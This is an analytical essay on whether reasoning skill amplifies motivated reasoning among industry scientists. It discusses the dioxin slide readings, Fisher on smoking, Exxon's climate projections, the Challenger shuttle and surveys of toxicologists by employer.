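# Does cognitive sophistication amplify motivated reasoning about the risks of one's own industry?

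## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion the person wants to be true, usually without their noticing. Psychologists have reported it on subjects from gun control to veganism. Some think it is strongest in people who reason best, because they are quickest to find arguments for what they want to believe. This matters for industry because people who understand a technology well often earn their living from it, and everyone else relies on them to judge how dangerous it is. Their skill might make them better at judging the danger accurately or at finding reasons to dismiss it.

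Suppose a chemist who works for a manufacturer has to judge whether one of its products causes cancer, using tumour counts from rats and mice that received the chemical for two years. Nobody asks her to lie, but if she concludes that the product is dangerous, her employer loses a market, her project may end, and she has to accept that she spent ten years on something that makes people ill. She also knows the chemical better than almost anyone outside the company. *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists*, an article written from within the chemical industry, defends people like her because of this expertise and argues that having a conflict of interest is different from being biased.

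Her data can be interpreted in quite different ways. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) compared three readings of the same rat-liver slides. The slides came from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. At the middle dose, the Dow team counted tumours in 20 of 50 livers. A pathologist who reread the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 counted 27. Seven pathologists who reread them in 1990, at the request of the paper industry, counted 9.

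Those numbers do not quite support a simple explanation based on who was paying. The 1990 panel used a newer system for classifying liver growths. The readers also differed over the rats that had received no dioxin, finding tumours in 9, 16 and 2 of 86 livers, so some of them were readier to call a growth a tumour. With those background rates subtracted, the middle dose raises the tumour rate by about 30 percentage points in Dow's reading, 35 in the agency's and 16 in the 1990 panel's. Dow's own scientists were much closer to the regulator than to the paper industry's panel. The slides do show that competent people can look at the same tissue and disagree by a factor of three. Even with the new system, the 1990 panel's seven pathologists had to settle their disagreements by majority vote.

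### Wanting a conclusion

The standard account of how wishes influence judgment comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. People may want an accurate answer, whatever it is, or they may want a particular answer. Kunda argued that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they search their memory for facts and rules to support it. They do not notice that the search is biased, or that with a different wish they might have built an equally good case for the opposite view. If they cannot find a respectable case, they often accept the unwelcome answer.

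The chemist may honestly argue that lower doses are safe because nearly all the tumours at the middle dose were in livers the chemical had already damaged, and lower doses don't cause that damage. Toxicologists have made this argument about dioxin in good faith, and it may be right. But she might never have looked for it if the tumour counts had been low.

Motivated reasoning is different from outright fraud. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (2020) distinguishes a broad sense of "industry bias", which includes fabricated results and deliberate misinformation, from a narrow one, in which researchers choose designs, interpretations and wordings that tend to favour their funders. Motivated reasoning belongs with the narrow sense, because a person who knowingly denies that a product is dangerous has still judged the risk correctly.

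### Which skill?

"Cognitive sophistication" is an umbrella term. It can mean general intelligence, education, expertise in a field, or numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. It can also mean cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first intuitive answer, which psychologists measure with problems whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* uses the label for scores on a scholastic aptitude test and on the reflection test. It also includes two dispositions, as distinct from abilities, under the label. These are "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys thinking, and "actively open-minded thinking", a willingness to take contrary evidence seriously.

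Even a single score may combine several of these. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* measured "numeric ability" with six items, some from numeracy tests and some from the reflection test.

Numeracy, reflection and expertise help in different ways, so a result about one may not hold for another. Numeracy helps the chemist turn raw counts into rates and compare them. Reflection makes her stop before she accepts the first pattern she sees. Only expertise gives her many specific reasons why a rat study might mislead, which she can use when she dislikes the result, though it also lets her see which of those reasons are bad. A numerate person who doesn't know toxicology lacks those reasons, so we can't infer how she will use them from how he handles a table. Political psychologists face a milder form of the same problem, and *On the independent roles of cognitive & political sophistication*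 (2022) accordingly treats reasoning skill and political sophistication as separate things.

### Three claims

Writers on this subject often run together three claims that differ a good deal in strength.

- **Insiders are biased.** People whose pay, career or professional identity depends on an industry judge its risks more favourably than the evidence warrants.
- **Skill does not protect them.** The more sophisticated insiders are as biased as the rest, but no more so.
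- **Skill amplifies the bias.** The more sophisticated insiders are more biased than the rest.

A finding that cognitive sophistication does not protect against a bias is easily mistaken for a finding that it amplifies the bias. In 2012 Richard West and two colleagues published a paper whose title states that cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Jonah Lehrer wrote about it for *The New Yorker* under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong forum post, criticized Lehrer for turning a point about one bias into the general claim that smart people are more susceptible to biases. But West and his colleagues had written that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability.

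The difference affects how far to trust an expert. If skill has no effect on motivated reasoning, one can correct every insider's opinion by the same amount and still prefer the best-informed insiders. But if skill amplifies it, the correction has to be larger for insiders with more expertise.

### The test

To tell the claims apart, researchers need to know how accurate people are on evidence they welcome and on evidence they do not, at different levels of skill. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a typical design, in which people with known political views interpret a small table of results and chance decides which answer the table supports. The analysis then comes down to one equation:

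accuracy = a + b(welcome) + c(skill) + d(welcome × skill)

"Welcome" is 1 when the correct answer is the one the person wants, and 0 otherwise. "Skill" is 1 for high-skill people and 0 for low-skill people. Then *a* is the accuracy of low-skill people on unwelcome evidence, and *b* is how much more accurate they are when the evidence is welcome. *c* is how much more accurate high-skill people are than low-skill people on unwelcome evidence. *d*, the interaction, is how much more high-skill people gain from welcome evidence than low-skill people do.

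In an invented example, low-skill people answer correctly 50% of the time when the answer is welcome and 40% when it is not, so *a* is 40 and *b* is 10. High-skill people answer correctly 80% of the time when the answer is welcome. Whether skill amplifies the bias depends on how often they are right when the answer is unwelcome.

| High-skill accuracy, welcome / unwelcome | Gap | c | d | Reading |
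|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 50% | 30 points | 10 | +20 | Skill amplifies the bias |
| 80% / 70% | 10 points | 30 | 0 | Skill does not protect |
| 80% / 78% | 2 points | 38 | −8 | Skill reduces the bias |

The claim that insiders are biased is about the gap itself, which is *b* for the less skilled and *b* + *d* for the more skilled. The other two claims depend on *d*, which must be positive for amplification and zero for "no protection", with the gap remaining. Supporting "no protection" requires an estimate of *d* precise enough to rule out any interaction large enough to matter. Failing to detect an interaction is not sufficient, because a small study would miss almost any effect.

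Skill can also amplify bias and still be useful. In the top row, high-skill people are three times as biased as low-skill people but still more accurate, even on unwelcome evidence (50% against 40%). In all three rows, someone who could ask only one person for the right answer would do better to ask a high-skill person. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* calls the distance between a judgment and the correct one absolute bias, and the direction of the error directional bias. In the middle row, skill reduces absolute bias but doesn't change directional bias.

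Whether the data show amplification can depend on the scale. The middle row has no interaction when measured in percentage points, but welcome evidence multiplies the low-skill group's odds by 1.5 and the high-skill group's by about 1.7, which looks like slight amplification. It therefore helps to analyse such data in more than one way, as Stagnaro and colleagues did.

Researchers usually use people's political side to infer which conclusions they would welcome, but it is a rough guide. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), political outlook correlated only weakly (0.24) with the belief that gun control increases crime. Employment may be just as rough a guide, since some company toxicologists take pride in catching hazards. Researchers must also separate what people want to be true from what they already believed, as *Reasoning about climate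 change* (2023) stresses.

Motivated reasoning is harder to test in industry insiders than in voters. In a political experiment, the left and right want opposite answers, so any quirk that makes one version of the table easier to read cancels out when the two camps are compared. Employees of a chemical company all have the same reason to hope that the chemical is safe, so a study of insiders needs a comparison group of equally qualified people with nothing at stake.

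A test also needs correct answers to score against, and real risks seldom have them. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) points out that in many studies nobody can say what an unbiased response would look like. For example, when people rate the strength of a piece of evidence on a scale, no point on the scale is the correct one. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) reports a 1993 survey that gave Canadian toxicologists a task close to the chemist's own. They saw a summary of four studies of an unnamed "Chemical B", in male and female rats and mice, and graded the evidence of cancer in each. Only eight of them, under 6%, matched the majority of the official US expert panel on all four. I suspect few toxicologists would conclude that the rest were wrong.

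### Gaps between experts, employers and the public

Without a known correct answer, people compare groups instead, and the most familiar comparison is between experts and the public. For 36 of the 38 hazards in the Canadian survey, members of the public were more likely than toxicologists to rate the risk as high. This difference alone doesn't prove bias, because the experts may be right.

On some points the toxicologists are plainly right. A basic principle of toxicology is that the dose makes the poison, but in *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic found that fewer than a quarter of a national US sample recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer. Other points are open even among toxicologists. In Canada, 51% of them agreed that a chemical shown to cause cancer in animals can be presumed to cause it in humans, compared with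 82% of the public. Self-interest is a poor explanation of the overall gap between toxicologists and the public, since only 14% of the toxicologists gave private industry as their main affiliation.

A better comparison is between experts in the same field who have different employers. If their risk judgments differ by employer, that is an affiliation effect. Slovic and colleagues found one but interpreted it cautiously. The industry toxicologists in their survey had more experience with human subjects and product testing, while the academics did more research and worked more with animals. Either background could change how a toxicologist interprets a rat study, even without motivated reasoning.

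Even if a study could remove such differences in experience, two explanations of the affiliation effect would remain. On the *influence* account, the job changes people's views, so a toxicologist who joins a manufacturer slowly comes to judge its products safer. On the *selection* account, people choose employers who fit the views they already hold, and those who grow worried leave. Selection is worth taking seriously because toxicologists' technical judgments of Chemical B correlated with things as remote from it as their sex and their view of nuclear power, and people who differ in these ways may well choose different employers.

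Only influence is motivated reasoning caused by the job, but a regulator who takes advice from the industry's staff gets advice that leans the same way under influence or selection. The remedies differ. Protecting a scientist's salary from the consequences of her findings might reduce influence but would do little about who applied for the post. To separate the two, researchers would have to record people's judgments before they take the job and again some years later, or assign the stake at random.

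### From political opinion to industry risk

Much of the evidence on amplification concerns political opinion, and getting from there to the chemist takes two steps.

Studies of partisans apply to the chemist only if her motives affect reasoning in the same way as theirs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, define politically motivated reasoning by the wish to reach conclusions that suit one's political group. The chemist's motives are pay, career and pride in her work. Psychologists disagree about how different these motives are. Kunda counted any wish, including a wish for material gain. Others, as Hutmacher and colleagues report, think such wishes bias reasoning only when they involve a person's sense of who they are. On this view, bad news about coffee would threaten a drinker's identity as a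 coffee drinker more than their enjoyment of coffee. If they are right, the chemist resembles a partisan, with her profession in place of a party. But if money can bias reasoning without involving identity, studies of partisans may reveal little about her.

Mistakes also have worse consequences for a chemist than for a voter. Misreading a study of gun control has almost no effect on the voter, but a chemist who misjudges a carcinogen may face lawsuits, a ruined reputation or her own exposure to it. That should strengthen her wish to be accurate, at least where the error would come to light within her career, which it may not, since cancers can take decades to appear.

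The effect must also hold when the skill is expertise in a field rather than numeracy or reflection. The two steps are hard to separate because knowledge and stake tend to grow together in a profession, whereas a voter can be good with numbers without caring more about politics. Someone with twenty years in the industry knows more than a newcomer and has more to lose. If the veterans were more biased, *d* would be positive, but the cause might be their larger stake rather than their greater skill. A direct test would need to measure skill and stake separately in working professionals, and to randomly assign which conclusion the evidence supports.

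## Industry scientists and the risks of their own products, 1957 to 2007

Before 2007 nobody seems to have run such a test on the scientists of a tobacco, oil or chemical company. The evidence from those years consists of a few famous cases, which conflict, and a series of surveys that compare experts by employer.

### Fisher on smoking

In 1957 Ronald Fisher wrote to the *British Medical Journal* to object to its call for a publicity campaign against cigarettes. Fisher had founded much of modern statistics, including the theory of randomised experiments. He also smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had by then followed some 40,000 British doctors and found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer more than twenty times as often as non-smokers.

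Fisher accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated but disputed that smoking caused the cancer. Nobody had assigned people to smoke at random, so he thought two other explanations were possible. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke for relief, or some genes might make people prone to both smoking and cancer. To support the genetic explanation, he published data on German twins in *Nature* in 1958. Smoking habits clearly differed in 24% of identical pairs and 51% of fraternal pairs, which suggested that genes influence who smokes. He also emphasized a result from Doll and Hill's first study that was awkward for the causal explanation. Among male smokers, 62% of the lung cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the other patients.

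These were fair points to raise, but they could not carry the weight Fisher put on them. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that a gene multiplies its carriers' risk of lung cancer by *r*. If a share *p₁* of smokers and a share *p₀* of non-smokers carry the gene, then

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = (1 + p₁(r − 1)) ÷ (1 + p₀(r − 1))

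When the gene is more common in smokers, this ratio is smaller than *p₁* ÷ *p₀*, however large *r* is. To explain a twentyfold difference in risk, the gene would have to be more than twenty times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. Fisher's twin data did not show a link nearly that strong. A gene also could not explain why the risk falls after people quit. The idea that people smoke to relieve an early cancer does not fit the fact that most smokers start in their teens, decades before they fall ill. A later American Cancer Society study of about a million people also contradicted the result on inhaling, finding more lung cancer among those who inhaled deeply.

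Fisher examined the flaws in Doll and Hill's evidence far more closely than the flaws in his own hypothesis, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts. His skill plainly didn't prevent this, but we can't tell whether it made the problem worse, because we have no similar but less able scientist on the same fees to compare him with. His motive is also uncertain. Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather, who wrote his Royal Society memoir, thought the money mattered less than his dislike of puritanism and the comfort he took in tobacco. As a geneticist, he may also have looked for hereditary causes regardless of what he wanted to be true. In 2008 geneticists found variants that increase both how heavily people smoke and their risk of lung cancer, but the effect is far too small to vindicate his argument.

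### Exxon on global warming

Exxon's scientists projected global warming accurately, though the conclusion was at least as unwelcome to their employer. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 temperature projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with that warming, depending on the counting method and whether one corrects for the actual rise in greenhouse gases. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in academic and government models of the period.

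Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming no warming at all. A perfect projection scores 100%. The models that Exxon's scientists built or ran themselves averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's worst projection was its earliest, from 1977, and it erred against the company's interest by predicting too much warming.

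Exxon's public statements were very different from its scientists' work. By 2000 the company's scientists had been making reasonable climate predictions for about twenty years, but that year its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

The case shows that a financial stake doesn't always corrupt experts' judgment, but not whether Raymond was deceiving himself or other people. However, 11 of the 12 projections from Exxon's own models had academic co-authors, who could have corrected any bias. The other, from 1982, seems to have come from Exxon's staff alone. It scored 82%, though it narrowly failed the test of consistency with observed warming. Supran and Oreskes have a stake too, because they have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature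 record.

### Engineers and managers on the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman (1986) found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The shuttle programme flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

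Feynman described how officials reasoned that the rubber seals in the booster rockets were safe. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one seal to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a seal would fail once it was cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". But the engineers had designed the seals not to erode at all, and nobody understood why some eroded more than others.

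The same thing happened with the main engines. Under the original rule, a part could fly for a given time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failing. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after 1,375 seconds, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It defended this as cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that is 1,900. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had a total of 17 cracked blades.

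The managers' figure looks very like motivated reasoning. Feynman allowed that they may have sincerely believed it, or may have exaggerated it to secure government funding. Either way, the insiders who knew the hardware best were more worried, which is the opposite of what amplification would suggest. But the managers had budgets and launch dates to defend as well as less contact with the machinery, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of having a stake in the outcome.

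Engineers did not all agree either. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, put the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers were thus over 30 times as optimistic as NASA's and at least 100 times as optimistic as the consultant. The shuttle's flight record can't settle who was right, so it can't show whether this gap reflects bias. No engine failure destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, as one would expect if Rocketdyne's figure were correct. But the same record would occur about two times in three on Marshall's figure, and one time in four if the true chance were 1 in 100. Feynman also gathered the estimates partly through informal interviews, and did not report how many people gave each one.

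### Comparing experts by employer

Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, interviewed 136 specialists in workplace hazards, all occupational physicians or industrial hygienists. They worked for industry, government or universities in and around New York, Cincinnati and two urban areas of North Carolina. She asked whether a substance that conclusively causes tumours in laboratory animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans. In industry 27% agreed, compared with 52% in universities and 69% in government.

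Very few of the industry specialists wanted weaker environmental rules, and 89% supported the goal of reducing cancer risks even if it raised prices. But they were much more satisfied with the status quo than the government specialists were. Two-thirds of the industry specialists wanted to keep the rules protecting workers from risks such as cancer as they were, while 80% of the government specialists wanted them stricter.

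Three later surveys of toxicologists asked a similar question. Neil and colleagues surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and published the full results in 1992, under Neil's earlier surname, Kraus. Slovic and colleagues repeated much of the survey in Canada in 1993, where 150 of the national society's 490 members replied. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports that 312 of 857 members replied to a British version in 1994. All three asked whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes us "reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. They also asked, more generally, whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

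| Toxicologists who agreed | Industry | University | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada: animals predict humans in general | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Canada: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain: animals predict humans in general | 52% | 37% | 50% |
| Britain: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 30% | 39% | 35% |

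In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least willing to infer that a substance causes cancer in humans because it does in animals. The gap between industry and university toxicologists was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Taken individually, the Canadian and British gaps are within the margin of error. The margin is about 20 points in Canada, because each group had between 37 and 60 people, and about 13 in Britain.

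Comparing answers to the two questions shows that industry toxicologists distrusted animal tests more when the tests found cancer, rather than in general. In Canada, they trusted animal tests about as much as everyone else until the question mentioned a finding of cancer. Their agreement then fell by 26 points, about twice as far as in the other two groups. In Britain, it fell by 22 points, while the academics' agreement rose slightly. American industry toxicologists had slightly more faith than their colleagues in animal tests generally, but less once a test pointed to cancer.

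One would expect this pattern if people trusted a method less when its results were unwelcome. But there is also an innocent explanation: as with dioxin, the tumours may come from tissue damage that only high doses cause. In the British survey, 86% of all toxicologists agreed that animal studies overestimate human risk for reasons of this kind. A positive result therefore deserves more suspicion than a negative one, and people who test products for a living may feel this more strongly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to ask about a study that found *no* cancer, because a toxicologist biased towards judging products safe should trust animal studies more in that case. The published results include no such question.

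### Choices that science leaves open

Animal tests are one of many points at which the data are insufficient and a scientist must make an assumption. A 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Lynn describes, identified close to fifty points in a risk assessment where scientists must choose among several plausible options.

Scientists have also disagreed about the shape of the dose-response curve, which relates the dose of a substance to the chance of cancer. Researchers can measure the effects of high doses, but they want to know about low ones. On the *threshold* model, the body copes with small amounts of damage, so there is no extra cancer below a certain dose. On the *linear* model, a single hit on a single cell can start a tumour, so the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. A study with fifty rats at each dose could not tell the models apart at low doses,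 because it would almost certainly miss a risk of one in a thousand. In Lynn's interviews, 80% of industry specialists believed that carcinogens have thresholds, compared with 37% of those in government. Most of the academics believed this too.

Choices like these allow affiliation to affect a risk estimate without anyone making an error that a reviewer could catch. Their effects also compound. If the chemist from the opening example makes five such choices, and each time picks a defensible option that halves the estimated risk, her final estimate will be 32 times lower than that of a colleague who chose the other option each time.

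*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that scientists' values and worldviews influence them most when they work at the limits of their expertise. If so, better knowledge should leave less room for bias on questions that knowledge can settle, but not on questions that nobody can settle.

### Scientists on both sides of the nuclear debate

Nuclear energy raises the same problem with more money at stake. Nobody knows for certain how much cancer very low doses of radiation cause, but regulators still have to set limits. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) cites a US government estimate that the cost of a planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada would rise from $35 billion to over $1 trillion if the permitted dose fell from 100 millirem a year to less than 10.

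For *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Barke and Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear and other environmental risks. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw more danger in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. This difference held regardless of their field of research.

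Government scientists were the most protective group in Lynn's study, but here the federal ones were among the least worried. The federal government built nuclear weapons and was responsible for disposing of nuclear waste, so it had its own interests to defend. Government scientists may have reasons to find risks when their agency regulates a technology and to find none when it promotes one, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a neutral baseline for measuring industry's bias.

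Silva, Jenkins-Smith and Barke (2007), in *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms*, compared scientists from opposing sides of the nuclear debate. The 2006 working paper gives detailed figures for 872 scientists at four national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear programmes. All had a master's degree or a doctorate. They said which of three models they thought most likely to be true, and then which one regulators should assume when setting safety standards. The choices were the threshold model, the linear model and a *supralinear* model, in which low doses do disproportionate harm.

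As one would expect, laboratory scientists favoured the threshold model more often than the Union's members did, by 70% to 48%, but it was the most popular choice in both groups. That so many of the industry's critics believed in a threshold suggests the belief was not mainly a way to protect one's industry. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2005 that the evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model, which only 12% of the laboratory scientists and 21% of the Union's members had picked.

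Both groups became more cautious when they turned to safety standards. Among those who gave definite answers, 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the Union's members wanted regulators to assume a more dangerous curve than the one they themselves thought likely. Fewer than 1% in either group wanted regulators to assume a less dangerous one. The laboratory scientists' scientific beliefs may still have leaned towards their employers' interests, but only 28% of them wanted regulators to use the threshold model, which would have saved their programmes a great deal of money.

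### Other explanations for the gaps

None of these surveys followed anyone from before they took the job, so none can separate selection (people's existing views affecting which jobs they end up in) from influence (the job changing their views). Several details suggest that selection accounts for at least part of the gaps.

People join the Union of Concerned Scientists because of their views, which makes it an extreme case. Barke and colleagues name this kind of selection, peer influence and organisational interests as likely sources of the differences. In Lynn's interviews, scientific beliefs correlated with politics. Among the specialists who told her how they had voted in 1980, 31 of the 49 who believed in thresholds had chosen Ronald Reagan over Jimmy Carter, compared with 8 of the 26 who did not. Working in industry might make people more likely to vote for Reagan, but it seems at least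 as likely that conservatives are more willing to take industry jobs.

In the British survey, toxicologists rated 29 hazards. For six of them, the share of academics who answered "moderate" or "high" was more than 15 points above the share of industry staff. The six included prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, workplace chemical pollution, alcohol and suntanning. Toxicologists in industry might well want to think the first three are safe, but a chemical company gains nothing when its staff think suntanning is harmless. A general tolerance of risk, which people could bring with them to the job, explains the gaps on alcohol and suntanning better than loyalty to a product does.

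Sex also explains a small part of the gap between university and industry toxicologists. For 27 of the 29 hazards, British women were more likely than men to rate the risk as moderate or high, and women made up 38% of the academic toxicologists but only 23% of those in industry. Even if women were 20 points more likely than men to infer human cancer from animal cancer, the difference in staffing would account for only 3 points of the 10-point gap between universities and industry.

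Discipline has a clearer effect. In Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey, life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy than physicists, chemists and engineers did. A survey comparing engineers at a laboratory with biologists at a university would therefore find a gap even if employers had no influence. Barke and Jenkins-Smith still found differences between employers after correcting for discipline, as did Lynn after correcting for age, sex, region, religion and family background. Neither analysis rules out the possibility that scientists with different temperaments end up working for different employers.

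The surveys are decent evidence that experts' judgments of risk differ by employer, usually in the employer's favor. They don't show which group is closer to the truth. The US panel's verdict on Chemical B is the closest thing to a known answer, and only 8 of the 312 British toxicologists matched it on all four studies. Slovic and colleagues did not report whether industry staff did worse than the rest.

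### Skill and experience

The surveys collected experts' views on risks but did not test the experts' skill, so none directly compared more and less skilled insiders. Barke and colleagues also excluded everyone without an advanced degree, which makes sense for a study of scientists but removes much of the variation in education that such a comparison would need.

Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, gave a similar questionnaire to 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company. The managers saw less risk in chemicals than members of the British Toxicology Society did. As with the shuttle, the people with less technical knowledge were more optimistic. But the sample of managers was very small and came from one company, many of the toxicologists did not work in industry, and senior managers have more to lose than toxicologists from bad news about chemicals.

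Lynn came closest to testing the interaction, *d*. She checked whether the effect of employer changed with age, a rough stand-in for experience. Age seemed to make some difference, but it was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence because the sample had only 136 people, about 45 for each type of employer. Splitting each type into younger and older leaves about 22 people per group, so the test could easily miss an interaction of 40 percentage points.

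Only the British survey in this set has a result for years of experience. Toxicologists who had spent more years on experimental work tended to see stronger evidence of cancer in the Chemical B studies (a correlation of 0.19), as did those who often worked with animals (0.16). The relationship is weak, with years of experimental work explaining less than 4% of the variation, and it may partly reflect where the toxicologists worked, because academics spent more of their time on research. If experience amplified bias, the relationship should weaken or reverse among toxicologists in industry. Slovic and colleagues had the data to check this but reported the correlation only for all the toxicologists together.

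## Why reasoning skill might serve self-deception: theories from 1979 to 2012

The surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists recorded opinions but not how people reached them. Experimental psychologists had been studying that since at least the 1950s, and had found that people judge evidence partly by whether they agree with its conclusion. Their best-known experiment dates from 1979. The idea that reasoning skill makes this bias worse came later and was based on weaker evidence.

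### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 48 Stanford students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One study compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. One found a deterrent effect and the other did not. The experimenters varied which method led to which conclusion, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

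The students rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading the same material, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become more hostile to it.

The claim that mixed evidence makes people's opinions diverge has not held up well. Lord and colleagues relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that mixed evidence only occasionally pushes people from moderate views to extreme ones.

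In the 1979 experiment, students first saw only a card with a study's result, and both supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved towards the evidence. Reading that executions deter murder moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty. Reading the opposite moved supporters 0.7 points and opponents 0.9 points against it. Their views diverged only after the experimenters handed out a description of each study's methods, with criticisms and replies. Kunda concluded that people will believe unwelcome evidence unless they are able to refute it.

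Lord and colleagues gave all participants the same criticisms. Outside the experiment, people have to think of their own, and someone who knows more can usually think of more. This is the basic argument that sophistication amplifies motivated reasoning, but the experiment cannot test it because Lord and colleagues did not measure anyone's skill.

### Education and one-sided argument

The education researcher David Perkins asked in 1985 whether schooling makes people argue more fairly. He compared first-year and fourth-year students in high school, college and graduate school, and counted the lines of argument they produced on social and political questions. Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, recalls that each year of education added about a tenth of a line of argument. Students at every level neglected the side they disagreed with.

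*Learning to reason* also describes experiments from the 1980s on intelligence. Among 99 college, law and education students, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test tended to give more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.37) but not for the other side (−0.08). In a smaller group of high school students, neither correlation was significant.

The gap between the two counts grows with intelligence, which looks like amplification, but a count of arguments doesn't measure how far anyone's belief is from the truth. A student may also leave out the other side because nobody asked for it. When Perkins's team explicitly asked 20 high school students for arguments on both sides, the average number against their own position rose from 0.8 to 2.0. Among another 20 people, who worked through a series of prompts with quotas to fill, the average rose from 0.7 to 5.6.

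Only 3 of the 20 people in the prompting experiment switched sides after producing these arguments. Participants with higher test scores tended to finish more confident than they started, but with so few people that result is suggestive at best.

### How people build the case they want

In Kunda's account, people need reasons that look objective before they can believe what they want, so skill at finding such reasons helps them believe it. The chemist from the opening example could find her reasons in several ways.

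The chemist could check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, gave 54 students a pair of short opposing arguments on each of seven issues, including abortion and hitting children. On five of the issues, students took longer to read the argument they disagreed with and rated it about half as strong. Similarly, the chemist would accept a study that found no tumours, but if a study found some, she would ask whether the rats were already sick. Each check might be sound, but making them only on unwelcome results would bias her conclusions.

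Extra checking can also be reasonable, since a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. Edwards and Smith left open whether their students had a motive or were just responding to a clash with their beliefs. An earlier experiment by Kunda comes closer to isolating the motive. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found an article about its dangers to women less convincing than women who consumed little did. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor.

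Readers spend part of the extra time on counterarguments. Edwards and Smith proposed that an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind, and that readers move on unless it clashes with those beliefs, in which case they search their memory for ways to refute it. When their students listed their thoughts about a conclusion they opposed, most of what they wrote was refutation. A toxicologist has far more knowledge to search than a layperson, which is one way expertise could enlarge the bias.

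She could also stop looking once a welcome result appears. Kunda credits Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues with the idea that people's wishes affect when their reasoning "freezes". In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Students who believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and repeated the test more often than students who believed it meant they were healthy.

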